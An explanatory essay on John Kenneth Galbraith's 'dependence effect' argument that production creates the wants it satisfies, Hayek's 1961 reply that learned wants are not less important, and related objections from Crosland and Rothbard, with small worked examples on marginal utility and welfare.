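# Galbraith's Dependence Effect and Hayek's Reply: May Producers Create the Wants They Satisfy?

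## What were Galbraith and Hayek disagreeing about?

In 1958 the economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued that when the production of goods also creates the desire for them, that desire is not evidence that the production matters. He used the term "dependence effect" for the way wants come to depend on the process that satisfies them. Friedrich Hayek replied in 1961 that people learn almost everything they want from other people, including a taste for novels, so a learned want may matter as much as any other.

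In this dispute, a want is any desire for a good or service, whatever its source. A need is different, since a person can need a vitamin without desiring it. Economists of the period, including Hayek, often wrote "need" when they meant a want. Galbraith used "urgency" to mean how much it matters that a want is satisfied.

### The two men and their texts

Galbraith moved from Canada to the United States in the 1930s and earned a doctorate in agricultural economics at Berkeley. During the Second World War he ran the price section of the federal Office of Price Administration. He then wrote for *Fortune*, became a professor at Harvard in 1949, and later advised President Kennedy, who sent him to India as ambassador. The economist David R. Henderson, who has little sympathy with Galbraith's views, writes in his Econlib entry that Galbraith was among the most widely read economists in the United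 States from the 1950s through the 1970s.

Hayek grew up in Vienna before the First World War. In an essay for the centenary of his birth, the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas (1999) called him and Milton Friedman perhaps the most influential free-market economists of the century. In his best-known book, *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), he attacked collectivism. By then, as *F. A. Hayek and the Rebirth of Classical Liberalism* (1982) describes, he was turning from economic theory to political thought, and the major result, *The Constitution of Liberty*, came out in 1960, a year before his reply to Galbraith.

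Galbraith set out the dependence effect in chapter 11 of *The Affluent Society*, a book about a country rich in private goods and poor in public services. He kept revising the book until its fortieth-anniversary edition in 1998, which has newer examples and figures but keeps most of the phrases Hayek attacked, nearly word for word. Galbraith already treated Hayek as an opponent in the book, quoting a sentence from *The Road to Serfdom* as an example of the fear that a growing government endangers liberty.

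Hayek's three-page reply, *The ‘Non Sequitur’ of the ‘Dependence Effect’*, appeared in the *Southern Economic Journal* in April 1961. Hayek accused Galbraith of a non sequitur, a conclusion that does not follow from its premises. He accepted that most wants have a social origin but denied that this showed anything about how important they are.

Henderson points out that Galbraith was willing to defend an economy that served frivolous wants, as long as the economy had not created those wants. Readers have often mistaken the disagreement for one about luxury. For example, DiLorenzo (2025), in *Hayek for the 21st Century*, reprints Hayek's article with an introduction in which Galbraith appears to hold that only innate needs matter.

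### Bread, and the falling value of more

The background to the argument is diminishing marginal utility, a doctrine that economics students learn early. The more of a thing a person already has, the less satisfaction one more unit of it brings. If u(q) is the satisfaction a person gets from q loaves of bread, then the gain from one more loaf, u(q + 1) − u(q), shrinks as q grows.

Economists arrived at this idea in the late nineteenth century, after long puzzling over why water, which everyone needs, costs so little while diamonds cost so much. Most people have plenty of water, so another bucket adds almost nothing to their satisfaction. They have few diamonds or none, so another would add more. The price people will pay depends on the value of one extra unit, not the value of the whole supply.

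Galbraith's example in chapter 10 is bread. Many people in the England of David Ricardo, the early nineteenth-century economist, had too little of it. A larger supply relieved hunger and might even lengthen lives, so a public-spirited person had good reason to care about anything that increased it. In the United States of Galbraith's time, bread was plentiful, and one more loaf hardly mattered to anyone.

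Galbraith extended this reasoning from a single good to goods in general. People in rich countries ate bread until another loaf was worth very little to them, then spent their growing incomes on other things. Since people bought these later, he presumed that such goods were less urgent. If he was right, each addition to total output matters less than the one before, and a rich society has less and less reason to treat production as its central business.

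The presumption is reasonable for goods that were on sale all along, because someone who buys bread before a carpet shows which he puts first. It is weaker for goods that did not exist yet. We cannot judge how badly people needed penicillin in 1900 from the fact that nobody bought it.

### Why economists would not compare yesterday with today

Economists did not draw Galbraith's conclusion, and much of chapter 10 is his account of how they avoided it.

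Economists began by declining to judge between goods. Alfred Marshall, whose textbook set the rules for the profession, had said that if two desires give a person equally strong incentives to act, the economist may provisionally treat them as equal. Marshall called this a starting point, but Galbraith complained that Marshall's successors never went beyond it and came to regard any remark about the frivolity of an expensive car as a sign of poor training. Economists also appealed to variety. A tenth loaf of bread adds less than the ninth, but a consumer who keeps adding new kinds of things, such as a first radio, can go on accumulating, as a museum does, without the wants becoming less urgent.

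The economists Galbraith criticized relied most on a ban on comparing a person's satisfactions at different times. Galbraith imagines a poor man whose rising income brings him a decent diet and a roof that no longer leaks. Later, much richer, he buys cable television and eccentric loafers. It seems plain that the loafers do less for him than the dry roof did. Economists of the time rejected this comparison. They argued that his circumstances had changed, he had changed with them, and no common standard remained.

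Satisfactions felt at different times are hard to compare because people never choose between them. An economist who watches a man choose between a loaf of bread and a newspaper can tell which he prefers at that moment, but the man never chooses between the relief he felt under his new roof and the pleasure he takes in his loafers twenty years later. The comparison is harder still between a whole society when it was poor and the same society when it is rich, because many of the people are different.

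Later theory made the ban stricter. Economists stopped treating satisfaction as a quantity (cardinal utility) and kept only the order in which a person ranks his options (ordinal utility). A ranking shows that he prefers a car to a bicycle, but not by how much. A higher income moves him to a position he ranks above the old one, but without amounts, economists cannot express the idea that each such move might matter less than the last.

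Taken strictly, the ban should have kept economists from claiming either that the loafers matter less than the roof or that they matter as much. But Galbraith complained that in practice economists came to assume that wants stay urgent however rich people become, and that supplying more goods therefore remains an urgent task.

Galbraith did not claim he could refute this. At the start of chapter 11 he grants that nobody can say for certain whether hunger hurts more than envy of a neighbour's new car, and that the case against his opponents, however plausible, "cannot be proven". Because he could not show that the wants of the rich were weak, he asked instead where those wants came from.

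### Keynes's two classes of needs

Keynes (1930) had ignored the ban. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, first given as a talk in 1928, he divided human needs into two classes. People feel absolute needs whatever the situation of others, but feel relative needs only if satisfying them brings a sense of superiority. He thought relative needs may well be insatiable, since they rise with the general level, but absolute needs can be satisfied to the point where people prefer to spend their energies on non-economic ends.

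Keynes therefore forecast that, without major wars or major population growth, mankind might solve its economic problem, the struggle for subsistence, within a hundred years, or at least have the solution in sight.

Galbraith took Keynes as an ally, remarking that Keynes had made no headway with the profession on this point. He also broadened Keynes's category of relative needs a little. Keynes had included only the desire to get ahead of other people, but in chapter 11 Galbraith also includes efforts to keep abreast of them. The wish to keep up with the neighbours is surely more common than the wish to look down on them, so Galbraith's category covers much more ordinary spending. Hayek thought absolute and relative needs were extremes, with most of the goods of civilised life between them.

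### Who should decide what an economy produces?

If economists may not rank wants themselves, they need another standard for judging an economy. The usual one is consumer sovereignty, the principle that consumers' own preferences should decide what firms produce and how economists judge the results. *Consumer Sovereignty*, an encyclopedia article, separates this normative principle from the descriptive claim, often made alongside it, that all economic activity ultimately aims to satisfy final consumers and that free markets respond to what they want.

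The economist W. H. Hutt coined the phrase "consumers' sovereignty" in *Economists and the Public* (1936). It puzzled people at first, and Desmarais-Tremblay, in *W. H. Hutt and the Conceptualization of Consumers’ Sovereignty* (2020), quotes a reviewer in *The Economic Journal* who could not understand what it meant. Hutt had politics in mind. He thought that buyers, by demanding goods or refusing them, exercise a power like that of voters. Persky observes in *Retrospectives* (1993) that Hutt paid only passing attention to maximising welfare. He asked why consumers, rather than somebody else, should hold so much power over production in a free society.

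Consumer sovereignty is easy to confuse with freedom of choice, but the encyclopedia article gives cases in which one exists without the other. A central authority could find out what people want through questionnaires or votes and direct resources accordingly, which would achieve consumer sovereignty without a market. Or the authority could decide for itself what to make, then let people buy the output freely at prices at which everything sells. Shoppers would then have freedom of choice, but their wants would not have influenced what was made. In practice the two usually go together, because watching what people buy is a much cheaper way to discover their wants than asking them.

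Advertising poses a problem for the principle. An ignorant buyer fails to get what he wants, and better information helps him get it. But an advertisement may persuade as well as inform, and persuasion can change what he wants. If sellers change buyers' wants often enough, satisfying those wants is no longer much evidence that an economy is doing well. Both Galbraith and Hayek saw this. They disagreed about how far sellers can in fact change anyone's wants, and about whether wants changed in this way are any less important.

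### Schools, cars and coercion

Galbraith wanted the United States to shift resources from private goods to public services. He thought the country had lost what he called social balance between the two. More cars call for more roads, parking space, traffic police and hospital beds, and public services had not kept up. His main example was Los Angeles, which had efficient factories, plenty of cars and, for many years, no municipal rubbish collection. Households burned their rubbish in home incinerators, and for part of each year the air was nearly unbreathable.

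The standard reply was that voters in a democracy decide how much private income to give up for public services, so if they choose few services, they must prefer private goods such as cars. Galbraith objected that this assumes people form their wants independently of producers, which the dependence effect denies. He argued that advertising promotes only private goods, and that the urge to match the neighbours also works mainly in their favour. Companies spent large sums persuading people to want more beverages, with no similar effort to make them want more schools. Public services would therefore always tend to lag. To pay for them he recommended, among other things, that states and cities make wider use of sales taxes. In later editions he noted with some satisfaction that legislators had cited his argument when they fought over such taxes.

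Hayek saw Galbraith's argument as a new form of socialism. In the article that DiLorenzo reprints, he traces the idea to the Saint-Simonians, French socialists of the early nineteenth century, whose followers had claimed ever since that mankind had solved the problem of production and only had to settle distribution. He wrote that socialists had spent a century promising more goods and, having failed to deliver them, now said that more goods were unimportant. In his view, they still aimed to enlarge "the share of the resources whose use is determined by political authority". He thought Galbraith was offering a scientific proof that would justify coercing people into spending their incomes on purposes Galbraith approved of.

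"Coercion" here means taxation, and Galbraith did not claim that taxes are voluntary. He objected that if compulsion rules out every public purchase, a community cannot choose a school over a second car, even when most of its members would be happier with the school. Hayek was thinking of the members who would not be happier, whom he called the "dissenting minority" in his closing pages.

Hayek also claimed that the whole argument of the book collapses once the inference in chapter 11 fails, which goes too far. The smog over Los Angeles was bad for people's lungs whether they had wanted their cars spontaneously or because General Motors had persuaded them, and an economist who accepts every consumer's wants at face value can still favour a municipal rubbish service. The origin of wants matters only to Galbraith's more ambitious claim, that a public that buys cars and votes down schools has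 made no independent choice between them.

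## How does Galbraith's argument work?

In *The Affluent Society*, Galbraith (1998) identifies two assumptions in economists' theory of consumer demand. The first is that wants stay urgent as people grow richer, which he could not disprove. The second, which he attacks in chapter 11, is that wants originate in the consumer's personality or that, wherever they originate, an economist can take them as given and ask only how to satisfy them.

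The view that wants begin with the consumer is a claim about psychology, so Galbraith can answer it by describing how people actually come to want things. But if an economist merely takes wants as given, without claiming anything about where they come from, Galbraith also has to explain why a want's origin should matter to anyone judging an economy.

### The steps

Galbraith wrote the chapter as an essay, with the steps of his argument out of order and many jokes in between. The main argument is roughly as follows.

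1. Economists defend the importance of producing more on the ground that it satisfies urgent wants.
2. In a rich society, production creates many of the wants it satisfies, partly because people copy each other's consumption and partly because producers advertise.
3. If a process creates a want, satisfying that want does not justify the process.
4. So, for much of what a rich society produces, economists cannot defend the production by pointing to the wants it satisfies.
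5. As output grows, production keeps creating new wants while it satisfies old ones.
6. So economists cannot assume that more output makes a society better off. Its welfare may be the same.

Step 3 is the circularity claim and step 6 is the welfare claim. The list leaves out two other claims Galbraith makes, because step 4 follows without them. The origin claim is that a want matters less if it did not begin with the person who has it. Galbraith writes that wants must be "original with himself" to be urgent. The other, which we can call the weakness claim, is that a want cannot be very strong if a firm had to advertise to arouse it.

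Galbraith often moves from one of these claims to another within a paragraph, but a reader can accept some and reject others. For example, someone may reject the origin claim because they think an acquired taste for coffee matters as much as any other taste, yet still doubt that a coffee company does people a service by spreading that taste and then selling them coffee. Hayek aimed his reply mainly at the origin claim.

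### Wants that spread from neighbour to neighbour

Step 2 covers two processes. Passive want creation works through emulation, as people see what others have and come to want it too. Galbraith writes, "One man's consumption becomes his neighbor's wish." Suppose a family buys a dishwasher, and the neighbors, who had washed up by hand for years without minding, now want one as well. By satisfying the first family's want, the factory has helped to create another, though nobody there intended it.

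Galbraith relies here on Keynes's remark that relative needs may be insatiable, and on the economist James Duesenberry, author of *Income, Saving and the Theory of Consumer Behavior* (1949). Duesenberry wrote that a higher standard of living was one of the principal goals of his society, and that the desire for superior goods "takes on a life of its own". He thought the resulting drive to spend might even be stronger than the needs the spending was supposed to satisfy.

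In the passage Galbraith quotes, Duesenberry describes a general drive towards better goods. Galbraith himself adds the claim that making a good creates the want for it. He argues that a society that prizes its ability to produce will judge people by what they own, so the more it produces, the more each person must own to keep the same standing. This is convincing for cars, which the neighbours can see, but less so for mattresses. Galbraith thought he could make the point without going as far as Duesenberry, who in his view reduced goods to symbols of prestige.

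In a note to later editions, Galbraith cited a statistical study by Houthakker and Taylor, which found that past consumption of most products mattered more to demand than price or income did. Galbraith took this to mean that demand contributes to its own growth. The finding fits his thesis, but ordinary habit could also explain it. People who drank coffee last year buy it again this year, but that does not show whether a neighbour, an advertisement or the taste of coffee first led them to drink it.

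### Wants that producers set out to create

Producers actively create wants through advertising and selling. Galbraith thought this linked production to wants even more directly, because the firm that makes the product also pays to create the desire for it. He observed that a new consumer product needs an advertising campaign to launch it, and that a firm planning to increase output must also plan to advertise more. Businesses therefore treat creating demand as no less important than making goods. He said that any student of business administration knew this, but that economists had chosen to ignore it.

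In *The Dependence Effect*, an anthology's reprint of the early text, Galbraith puts total advertising spending in 1956 at about ten billion dollars and says it had been rising by more than a billion a year for several years. *Consumer Behavior and the Dependence Effect* (1958), an abridged reprint of the same chapter, has the same figures. The 1998 edition instead gives about 110 billion dollars for 1987, after increases of some six billion a year. Galbraith did not adjust the amounts for inflation or compare them with the size of the economy. He used them only to argue that economists could not leave spending on this scale out of their theory of demand.

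His other revisions to this part of the chapter were slight. In the early text, he wrote that comparisons of a person's state of mind at different times rest on "doubtful grounds"; in 1998 he changed the phrase to "technically vulnerable ground". He also added the sentence "Expectation rises with attainment" to his account of emulation.

Galbraith conceded that not all advertising creates wants. A soap company may advertise to take customers from a rival, or to persuade people that its soap is different. In a note he argued that such rivalry ordinarily creates wants as well, and that economists had missed this because they paid too much attention to the rivalry. But if two companies' campaigns cancel each other out, people may want no more soap than before, so we cannot infer from the size of an advertising budget how many new wants the advertising produced.

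Galbraith also wavered over whether advertising creates desires or brings out desires that people already have. In chapter 11 he says that its central function is to create wants that did not exist before. But in chapter 1 he says that many of a rich person's desires are no longer evident to him, and become so only when advertising and salesmanship have "synthesized, elaborated and nurtured" them. If the person already had the desire but hadn't noticed it, the advertisement did something closer to informing him, and the circularity claim does not apply.

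### The demons, the squirrel and the doctor

Galbraith defends the circularity claim mostly with illustrations. In the first, demons assail a man every morning and fill him with a passion for silk shirts, kitchenware, chamber pots, or orange squash. Galbraith says that if the man did nothing to bring the demons, there is every reason to applaud the effort to find goods that satisfy the passion, however odd the goods are. But if he cultivated the demons himself, and his efforts to satisfy the passion stir them up further, he might wonder whether the solution was "more goods or fewer demons".

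The man wants the same shirts equally badly in both versions, but in the second he could also solve his problem by no longer cultivating the demons. This is the most useful part of the illustration because it shows what economists leave out if they consider only how to satisfy wants. A society that can have fewer wants by producing or advertising less should compare that option with producing more goods.

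The second illustration is a squirrel running in a wheel. The squirrel has to run to keep up with the wheel, but the wheel moves only because the squirrel is running. Galbraith compares an economist who urges more production to an onlooker who applauds the squirrel's efforts. He uses the wheel to illustrate the circularity claim, but it suits the welfare claim at least as well, since the squirrel's effort gets it nowhere.

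Galbraith's last analogy is about a humanitarian who has long believed that the town is short of hospital beds. He keeps asking passers-by for money to provide more, and refuses to notice that the town doctor is knocking over pedestrians with his car to keep the beds full. Galbraith is again mocking the economist, who keeps looking for ways to satisfy wants without asking who is producing them.

This is the best of the three as a model of advertising because one party creates the want and another suffers from it, whereas the man with the demons brought them on himself. It also limits what the circularity claim can prove. The full beds are no evidence that the town is better off for having the doctor, but a pedestrian with a broken leg urgently needs a bed, and it would be wrong to refuse him one because the doctor ran him over. A process can therefore create a want that is as urgent as any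 other.

When Galbraith says that production "only fills a void that it has itself created", he gives a reason to doubt the value of the whole cycle in which a firm arouses a want and then satisfies it, but not a reason to leave the want unsatisfied once people have it. For example, deciding whether to permit an advertising campaign for a new toy is different from deciding whether to buy the toy for a child who has seen the campaign and already wants it.

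Galbraith goes too far when he extends the circularity claim to wants that merely emerge "pari passu" (in step) with production. The claim holds only if the production is a cause of the want. A father's wages may rise in the same years that his growing sons become hungrier, but the wages did not cause the hunger, and the food they buy is worth as much as ever.

### "Original with himself"

When Galbraith first sets out the flaw in the economists' case, he gives three conditions for a person's wants to be urgent. They must originate with him, nobody else should have had to devise them on his behalf, and, most importantly, the production that satisfies them must not be what gave rise to them. The first condition is the origin claim and the last is the circularity claim, and Galbraith writes as if one were a stronger form of the other.

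A few paragraphs later, Galbraith writes that wants may have "bizarre, frivolous or even immoral origins" and there can still be an admirable case for a society that seeks to satisfy them. He thinks the case fails only if satisfying the wants is what creates them. This is hard to reconcile with the origin claim, and so is his demon example. In the version where the demons come uninvited, they instil the passion for silk shirts in the man, so it is hardly original with him, yet Galbraith applauds the search for shirts.

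Both passages fit the circularity claim well. Under that claim, a want can come from anywhere except the process that satisfies it, and demons, vanity and wickedness are all outside that process. A sympathetic reader can therefore treat "original with himself" as a loose way of saying "independent of the production in question". Galbraith gives this reading some support, since he concludes directly from the last of his three demands that the case for the urgency of production fails.

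But Galbraith's claim about the origin of wants was more than a slip, because he implies it again near the end of the chapter. He complains there that our concern for goods does not arise in "spontaneous consumer need", which implies that spontaneous wants have a standing that other wants lack. Hayek therefore had good reason to think that he was attacking something Galbraith had said.

Galbraith's argument is better without the origin claim, which would let him discount every want that people acquire from others. Without that claim it proves less, because he can question only production that creates the wants it satisfies, and he has to show, for each kind of good, that production created those wants.

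### The man who needs no advertising agency

Galbraith also argues, without relying on circularity, that if advertisers can create a want, it is "not very urgent". He says a hungry man does not have to be told that he needs food, and while hungry he is immune to the influence of the New York advertising agency Batten, Barton, Durstine & Osborn. Advertising can persuade only people whose physical needs are so well met that they do not already know what they want.

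Here Galbraith treats advertising as a sign that the want was weak, whereas his circularity claim was about what a want can justify. He makes a similar point about weak wants in his note on competitive advertising, where he says firms can manipulate desire on any appreciable scale only when people do not feel the need strongly.

This is partly right. If a firm has to spend heavily to make people want a new breakfast cereal, they were probably not suffering much without it. But how little they wanted the cereal before the campaign doesn't show how much they want it afterwards. A man who has never smoked has no craving for cigarettes, but an advertisement may persuade him to try one, and a year later the craving may be among the strongest he has.

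The inference also fails when people do not know what a product can do for them. Someone with an undiagnosed illness may learn from an advertisement that a treatment exists. The manufacturer has to advertise because patients lack information, yet the treatment may matter to them more than almost anything else they buy. Galbraith's example of a hungry man is unusual because the man already knows that food relieves hunger.

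The argument also doesn't show that passively created wants are weak. A man can envy his neighbour's new car without any advertising, and Galbraith granted at the start of the chapter that envy might hurt as much as hunger. He therefore has to rely on circularity for wants that spread by emulation.

### Why he says the marginal utility of output is zero

Towards the end of the chapter, Galbraith claims that demand for a substantial part of what a rich society produces would not exist if producers did not contrive it. Without that contrivance, the utility of this part is zero. If we regard it as the marginal part of output, the last portion to be added, then the marginal utility of total output "ex advertising and salesmanship", meaning without them, is zero.

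Let S(q, a) be the satisfaction that a household gets from a quantity of goods q when producers put an amount of selling effort a behind them. Let Δ be the additional goods that it would not want without the selling effort. Galbraith's claim is

S(q + Δ, 0) − S(q, 0) = 0.

If firms did not advertise, the extra goods would add nothing. This is compatible with

S(q + Δ, a) − S(q, a) > 0,

which means that once firms have advertised, the household gets something from the extra goods and is willing to pay for them.

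Murray Rothbard, an economist of the Austrian school, missed the qualification. In *Man, Economy, and State with Power and Market* he accused Galbraith of a hidden fallacy, which was to conclude that because marginal utility falls as income rises, it had already fallen to zero or nearly so. Rothbard replied that people go on working for their last thousand dollars, so they must value the goods more than the leisure they give up. But people do that work in a world full of advertising, so it supports the second formula, which Galbraith can accept, without counting against the first.

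Rothbard's objection does apply to chapter 10, where Galbraith presumes from the order in which people came to buy things that the marginal utility of the later ones is "small or even negligible". The principle of diminishing marginal utility implies that marginal utility falls, but not by how much.

Even with the qualification, the claim that the last portion of output has zero value depends on three assumptions that Galbraith does not show to be true. The first is that the advertised goods are the marginal ones, yet a household may buy advertised cigarettes before it pays for a dentist. The second is that advertising is the only thing sustaining demand for them, although on Galbraith's own account people would still copy their neighbours without it. The third is that people who no longer wanted the advertised goods would not want different goods instead. They might, and the last portion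 of output would then still be worth something to them.

The formulas also leave out the comparison that matters most for welfare, between S(q + Δ, a), the household's satisfaction with both the advertising and the extra goods, and S(q, 0), its satisfaction with neither. Suppose its satisfaction with neither is 100, and advertising lowers this to 95 by making the household discontented with what it has. If buying the goods then raises its satisfaction to 100, the household was right to buy, since it gained 5, but it is no better off than if the campaign had never run. If buying them raises its satisfaction to 103, the campaign and the goods together have left it better off. The household buys the goods in both cases, so we cannot tell the cases apart by watching what it buys.

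### Ten wants, eight of them met

Galbraith's claim about welfare is cautious. He argues that economists can no longer assume people are better off when overall output is higher, because their welfare "may be the same". When output is higher, producers and neighbours also create more wants, which take more goods to satisfy.

Suppose a household has 10 wants and can afford to meet 8 of them. Some years later its income has risen and it meets 12, but it now has 14 wants. The household is better off if we count the wants it meets, but not if we count its unmet wants, because it still has two.

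| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Wants met | 8 | 12 |
| Share of wants met | 80% | 86% |
| Wants met minus wants unmet | 6 | 10 |
| Wants unmet (the gap) | 2 | 2 |

The household has stood still only when measured by the gap. Philosophers who judge welfare by desires do not generally measure it this way. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, states the simplest version of the desire-satisfaction theory, on which a person's welfare depends on the extent to which their desires are satisfied. "Extent" could mean the number of desires satisfied or the share, and the household has gained on both. Mariqueo-Russell defends a theory on which fulfilled desires add to a person's welfare and frustrated desires subtract from it. If every desire counts equally, this theory gives the result in the third row of the table, which is a clear improvement.

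The gap measures welfare only if satisfying a want does no more than remove a lack. This is plausible for headaches. Someone who cures a headache is no better off than someone who never had one, and a drug company that caused headaches and then sold the pills would leave its customers no better off. It is much less plausible for a garden. Someone who comes to want a garden, gets one and enjoys it for thirty years seems to have gained something that a person who never wanted one has not.

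Every want must also count the same. Suppose the household's two unmet wants used to be heating and a dentist, and are now a boat and a second television. The gap has not changed, but the household is obviously better off. We cannot correct for this simply by giving more weight to the wants that people feel more strongly. Pigou (1951), in *Some Aspects of Welfare Economics*, pointed out that satisfaction is not always in proportion to the intensity of desire, since people may desire things that then disappoint them. This would matter a great deal if advertising raised desire more than it raised enjoyment.

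The gap also has to stay constant, and Galbraith gives no reason why it should. Let c be the average number of new wants that arise each time the household meets one more want. Meeting a want removes one from the unmet list and adds c to it, so the gap changes by c − 1. In the example, the household met four more wants and acquired four new ones, so c was 1 and the gap stayed at two. If c had been one half, the household would have acquired only two new wants and would now be meeting all 12 of its wants. If c were above 1, the gap would grow as the household became richer. Galbraith writes that the more wants people satisfy, "the more new ones are born", which is true for any c above zero, but his squirrel stays in the same place only if c is exactly 1.

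For Galbraith's argument to work, production must also have caused the new wants. If the household had 14 wants because a baby arrived, the same figures would be a strong argument for producing more.

If all these conditions held and the household had worked longer hours to pay for the four extra things, it would be worse off than before, because it would have given up leisure and still have two unmet wants. Galbraith's "may be the same" would then overstate the benefit of the extra production.

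Galbraith can make his cautious claim without establishing any of this. His opponents wanted to infer from higher output that people were better off. To block that inference, he needs only a possible case in which output rises and welfare does not, and the headaches are one. To show that welfare in the United States had in fact stopped rising, he would have to compare people's satisfactions before and after their wants changed, and he had conceded at the start of the chapter that such comparisons have a weak basis.

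## Is a want less important because it was learned?

Hayek agreed with Galbraith that production creates wants, and he calls that part of the argument perfectly true in the article as DiLorenzo reprints it. Galbraith was writing about rich countries, but Hayek thought that even in the most primitive culture people want things because they live among others who provide them, and that the wants we are born with are "probably confined to food, shelter, and sex".

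Hayek's list of innate wants is too short. Babies want company, and nobody has to learn to want pain to stop. But his argument requires only that people learn many of their wants and that some of these learned wants matter, and both premises are hard to deny.

### The missing premise

Hayek read chapter 11 as an argument with a step left out. With the step put back, it runs like this.

1. People would not have many of their unsatisfied wants if they lived on their own. They have them because others produce and use the goods.
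2. A want that a person would not have had on his own is not important.
3. So many of the wants that remain unsatisfied in a modern society are not important.

Hayek accepts step 1 but complains that Galbraith moves from there to the conclusion as if it were self-evident. He answers step 2, the origin claim, by applying it to everything else people have learned to want. If only innate desires mattered, he argues, then "the whole cultural achievement of man" would not matter either. Anyone unwilling to call culture unimportant therefore has to give up step 2.

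Hayek also distinguished learned wants from wants for status, so he placed most goods between Keynes's absolute and relative needs. Someone who hears a string quartet at a friend's house and wants to hear another has learned the want from someone else. She wants the feeling the music gave her, which she would not otherwise have known about, and is not trying to outdo her friend. Hayek suggests that all our aesthetic feelings are probably acquired this way.

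The same distinction applies to Galbraith's account of emulation. A neighbour's dishwasher may make a woman feel poor, or it may show her that the machine works. Hayek complains that people had come to treat all learning from others' experience as keeping up with the Joneses. The difference matters for the welfare claim because Keynes thought only the desire for superiority might be insatiable. A woman who wants a dishwasher because she has learned that it saves her an hour a day will be satisfied with one, even if her neighbours buy another.

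### Jane Austen and the poetry lesson

Hayek's main example is literature. Nobody wanted novels before somebody wrote one, so producing novels created the want they satisfy. He says that his own taste for Jane Austen, Anthony Trollope or C. P. Snow is not "original with myself", and asks whether it is therefore less important than, say, the need for education. If wants created this way were unimportant, music and painting would have little value too.

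Hayek then points out that state schools try to give children a taste for literature, and even employ writers to do it. Some pupils would never have cared for poetry without their teachers. He asks whether those teachers have done something reprehensible, and whether the pupils' taste for poetry is worthless.

The sentence Hayek quotes against Galbraith here is not quite what Galbraith wrote. Hayek joins the words "it does not arise in spontaneous consumer need" to a clause from several sentences later, in which Galbraith says that the utility of contrived goods, "ex contrivance, is zero". In the original, "it" refers to our concern for goods in general. Between the two passages, Galbraith also says that his claim is not true of all goods, but Hayek omits this restriction.

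But Hayek's example is a good objection even to the accurate text. Without the lessons, the poems would be worth nothing to the pupil, because he would never open the book. In the notation of the previous section, S(q + Δ, 0) − S(q, 0) = 0 holds for poetry if we let a stand for teaching instead of advertising. That is no reason to think less of poetry. So Galbraith may be right that part of a rich country's output would have no utility without advertising, but that alone is not an argument against that output.

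### Hungry people in good clothes

Hayek also considers spending that really is for show. He recalls a type of person once familiar in Europe who went without enough food in order to look respectable. He grants that this may have been misguided, but says it would not prove that such people had more income than they knew how to use wisely.

This undermines Galbraith's presumption in chapter 10 that people buy the more important things first. A clerk might pay for a clean collar every week and skip dinner to afford it. An economist who shared Galbraith's presumption would conclude that the clerk had met his need for food before he started buying collars. The example also counts against Galbraith's remark that a hungry man is immune to persuasion, because the clerk is hungry and has still been swayed by other people's opinions, though not by advertising.

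He could use more money whether or not respectability matters more to him than dinner. If it does, then a want that he learned from other people, and that concerns only his standing with them, is more urgent to him than hunger. If it doesn't, he is making a mistake, and his spending conceals an urgent need for food.

Higher output would not necessarily feed the clerk. If everyone's income rose, and the standard of respectable dress rose as fast, he would buy better collars and stay hungry. He could also eat properly on his present income if his neighbours cared less about collars. Galbraith's man with the demons could likewise be helped by reducing his wants instead of producing more goods, so the clerk's example does not refute the circularity claim.

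Hayek sums up the point by saying that people who spend unwisely may still have important unmet needs. Galbraith agreed that frivolous purchases don't show that people have everything they need. He thought Americans were buying cars while they lacked schools and clean air. But Hayek's examples are private needs, and he drew the opposite conclusion from Galbraith about who should do the spending.

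### A socialist makes the same objection

Hayek remarked that the intellectuals of the British Labour Party had received Galbraith's thesis with great enthusiasm. One of them, C. A. R. Crosland, a Labour politician who wrote *The Future of Socialism*, had already published Hayek's objection in a review of *The Affluent Society* in Partisan Review (1958), more than two years before Hayek's article came out. Crosland called himself "wholeheartedly a Galbraith disciple", so a dislike of public spending can't explain his objection.

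Crosland readily mocked longer tail fins on cars, but he thought the distinction between spontaneous and contrived wants was dangerous because it would condemn many other wants too. People learn from those around them to expect better food and housing than survival requires. In most countries, a large part of the population wants education so little that the state has to compel children to attend school. Governments have to campaign to persuade people to be immunised against typhoid and diphtheria. At eighteen, Crosland had no desire to enjoy opera or painting, and he was later glad that outside influences had given him one. He even defended some advertising, because it had persuaded households to want refrigerators and washing machines, which reduced drudgery.

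Education is the most awkward of these examples for Galbraith, because he wanted the country to spend more on schools. If only spontaneous wants are urgent, the want for schools fails that test about as badly as the want for tail fins.

Rothbard similarly complained in *Man, Economy, and State with Power and Market* that Galbraith never gives a standard for deciding which wants producers have created and which are legitimate. Galbraith also proposed using public education to change what citizens want, partly for its effect on "intellectual, literary, cultural and artistic demands", which Rothbard saw as a plain contradiction. It is one if Galbraith means the origin claim. If he means only the circularity claim, he can still favour the schools, provided he defends them by what they do for the pupils and doesn't cite the pupils' new tastes as proof that the schools were needed.

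### Immunisation and the claim that promoted wants are weak

Immunisation is also a good test of Galbraith's claim that a want cannot be very urgent if somebody has to promote it.

Suppose that an unprotected child has a 1 in 500 chance of catching a disease, and that the disease kills a tenth of the children who catch it. In a country with a million unprotected children, 2,000 would catch it and 200 would die. But any one child's chance of dying of it would be only 1 in 5,000, so most parents would never know a family that had lost a child this way. They would have little reason to think about the injection, and might put it off even if they knew what it was for.

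The health authorities therefore have to advertise. Parents felt the want weakly, as Galbraith says, but satisfying it mattered a great deal. When he says that a want someone had to arouse cannot be very urgent, he is judging its importance by how strongly people felt it before the campaign. Importance and strength of feeling can differ greatly when a danger is rare or remote.

Galbraith could reply that parents already want their children to live, without being taught to by a campaign, and that the authorities promoting immunisation are mainly pointing out what that want requires. His claim would then apply only when advertisers create a want that serves no earlier one, so immunisation would not be a counterexample.

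I think this reply is right about immunisation, but it weakens Galbraith's case considerably elsewhere. The household that bought a washing machine already wanted to spend less of the week scrubbing clothes, so the advertisement also pointed out a way to meet an existing want. Rothbard accused Galbraith of failing to separate firms that find a better way to satisfy a given want from firms that induce a new one. With this reply, Galbraith would have to make that distinction by going through advertised goods one at a time and asking what each was for. He could no longer conclude that a want was weak just because a firm had advertised.

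Opera is a harder case than either. Crosland came to enjoy something he had previously had no wish to enjoy, and he did not think this made the enjoyment any less real. He does not seem to have gone to the opera as a means to something he had wanted all along.

### Crosland's shorter route

Having rejected the distinction, Crosland argued that Galbraith did not need it. Galbraith could rely on the common-sense judgment that the last additions to output in the United States of 1958 were in general much less urgent than the last additions a hundred years earlier, whether the new goods satisfied spontaneous wants or created ones. Crosland believed that most of the population would agree.

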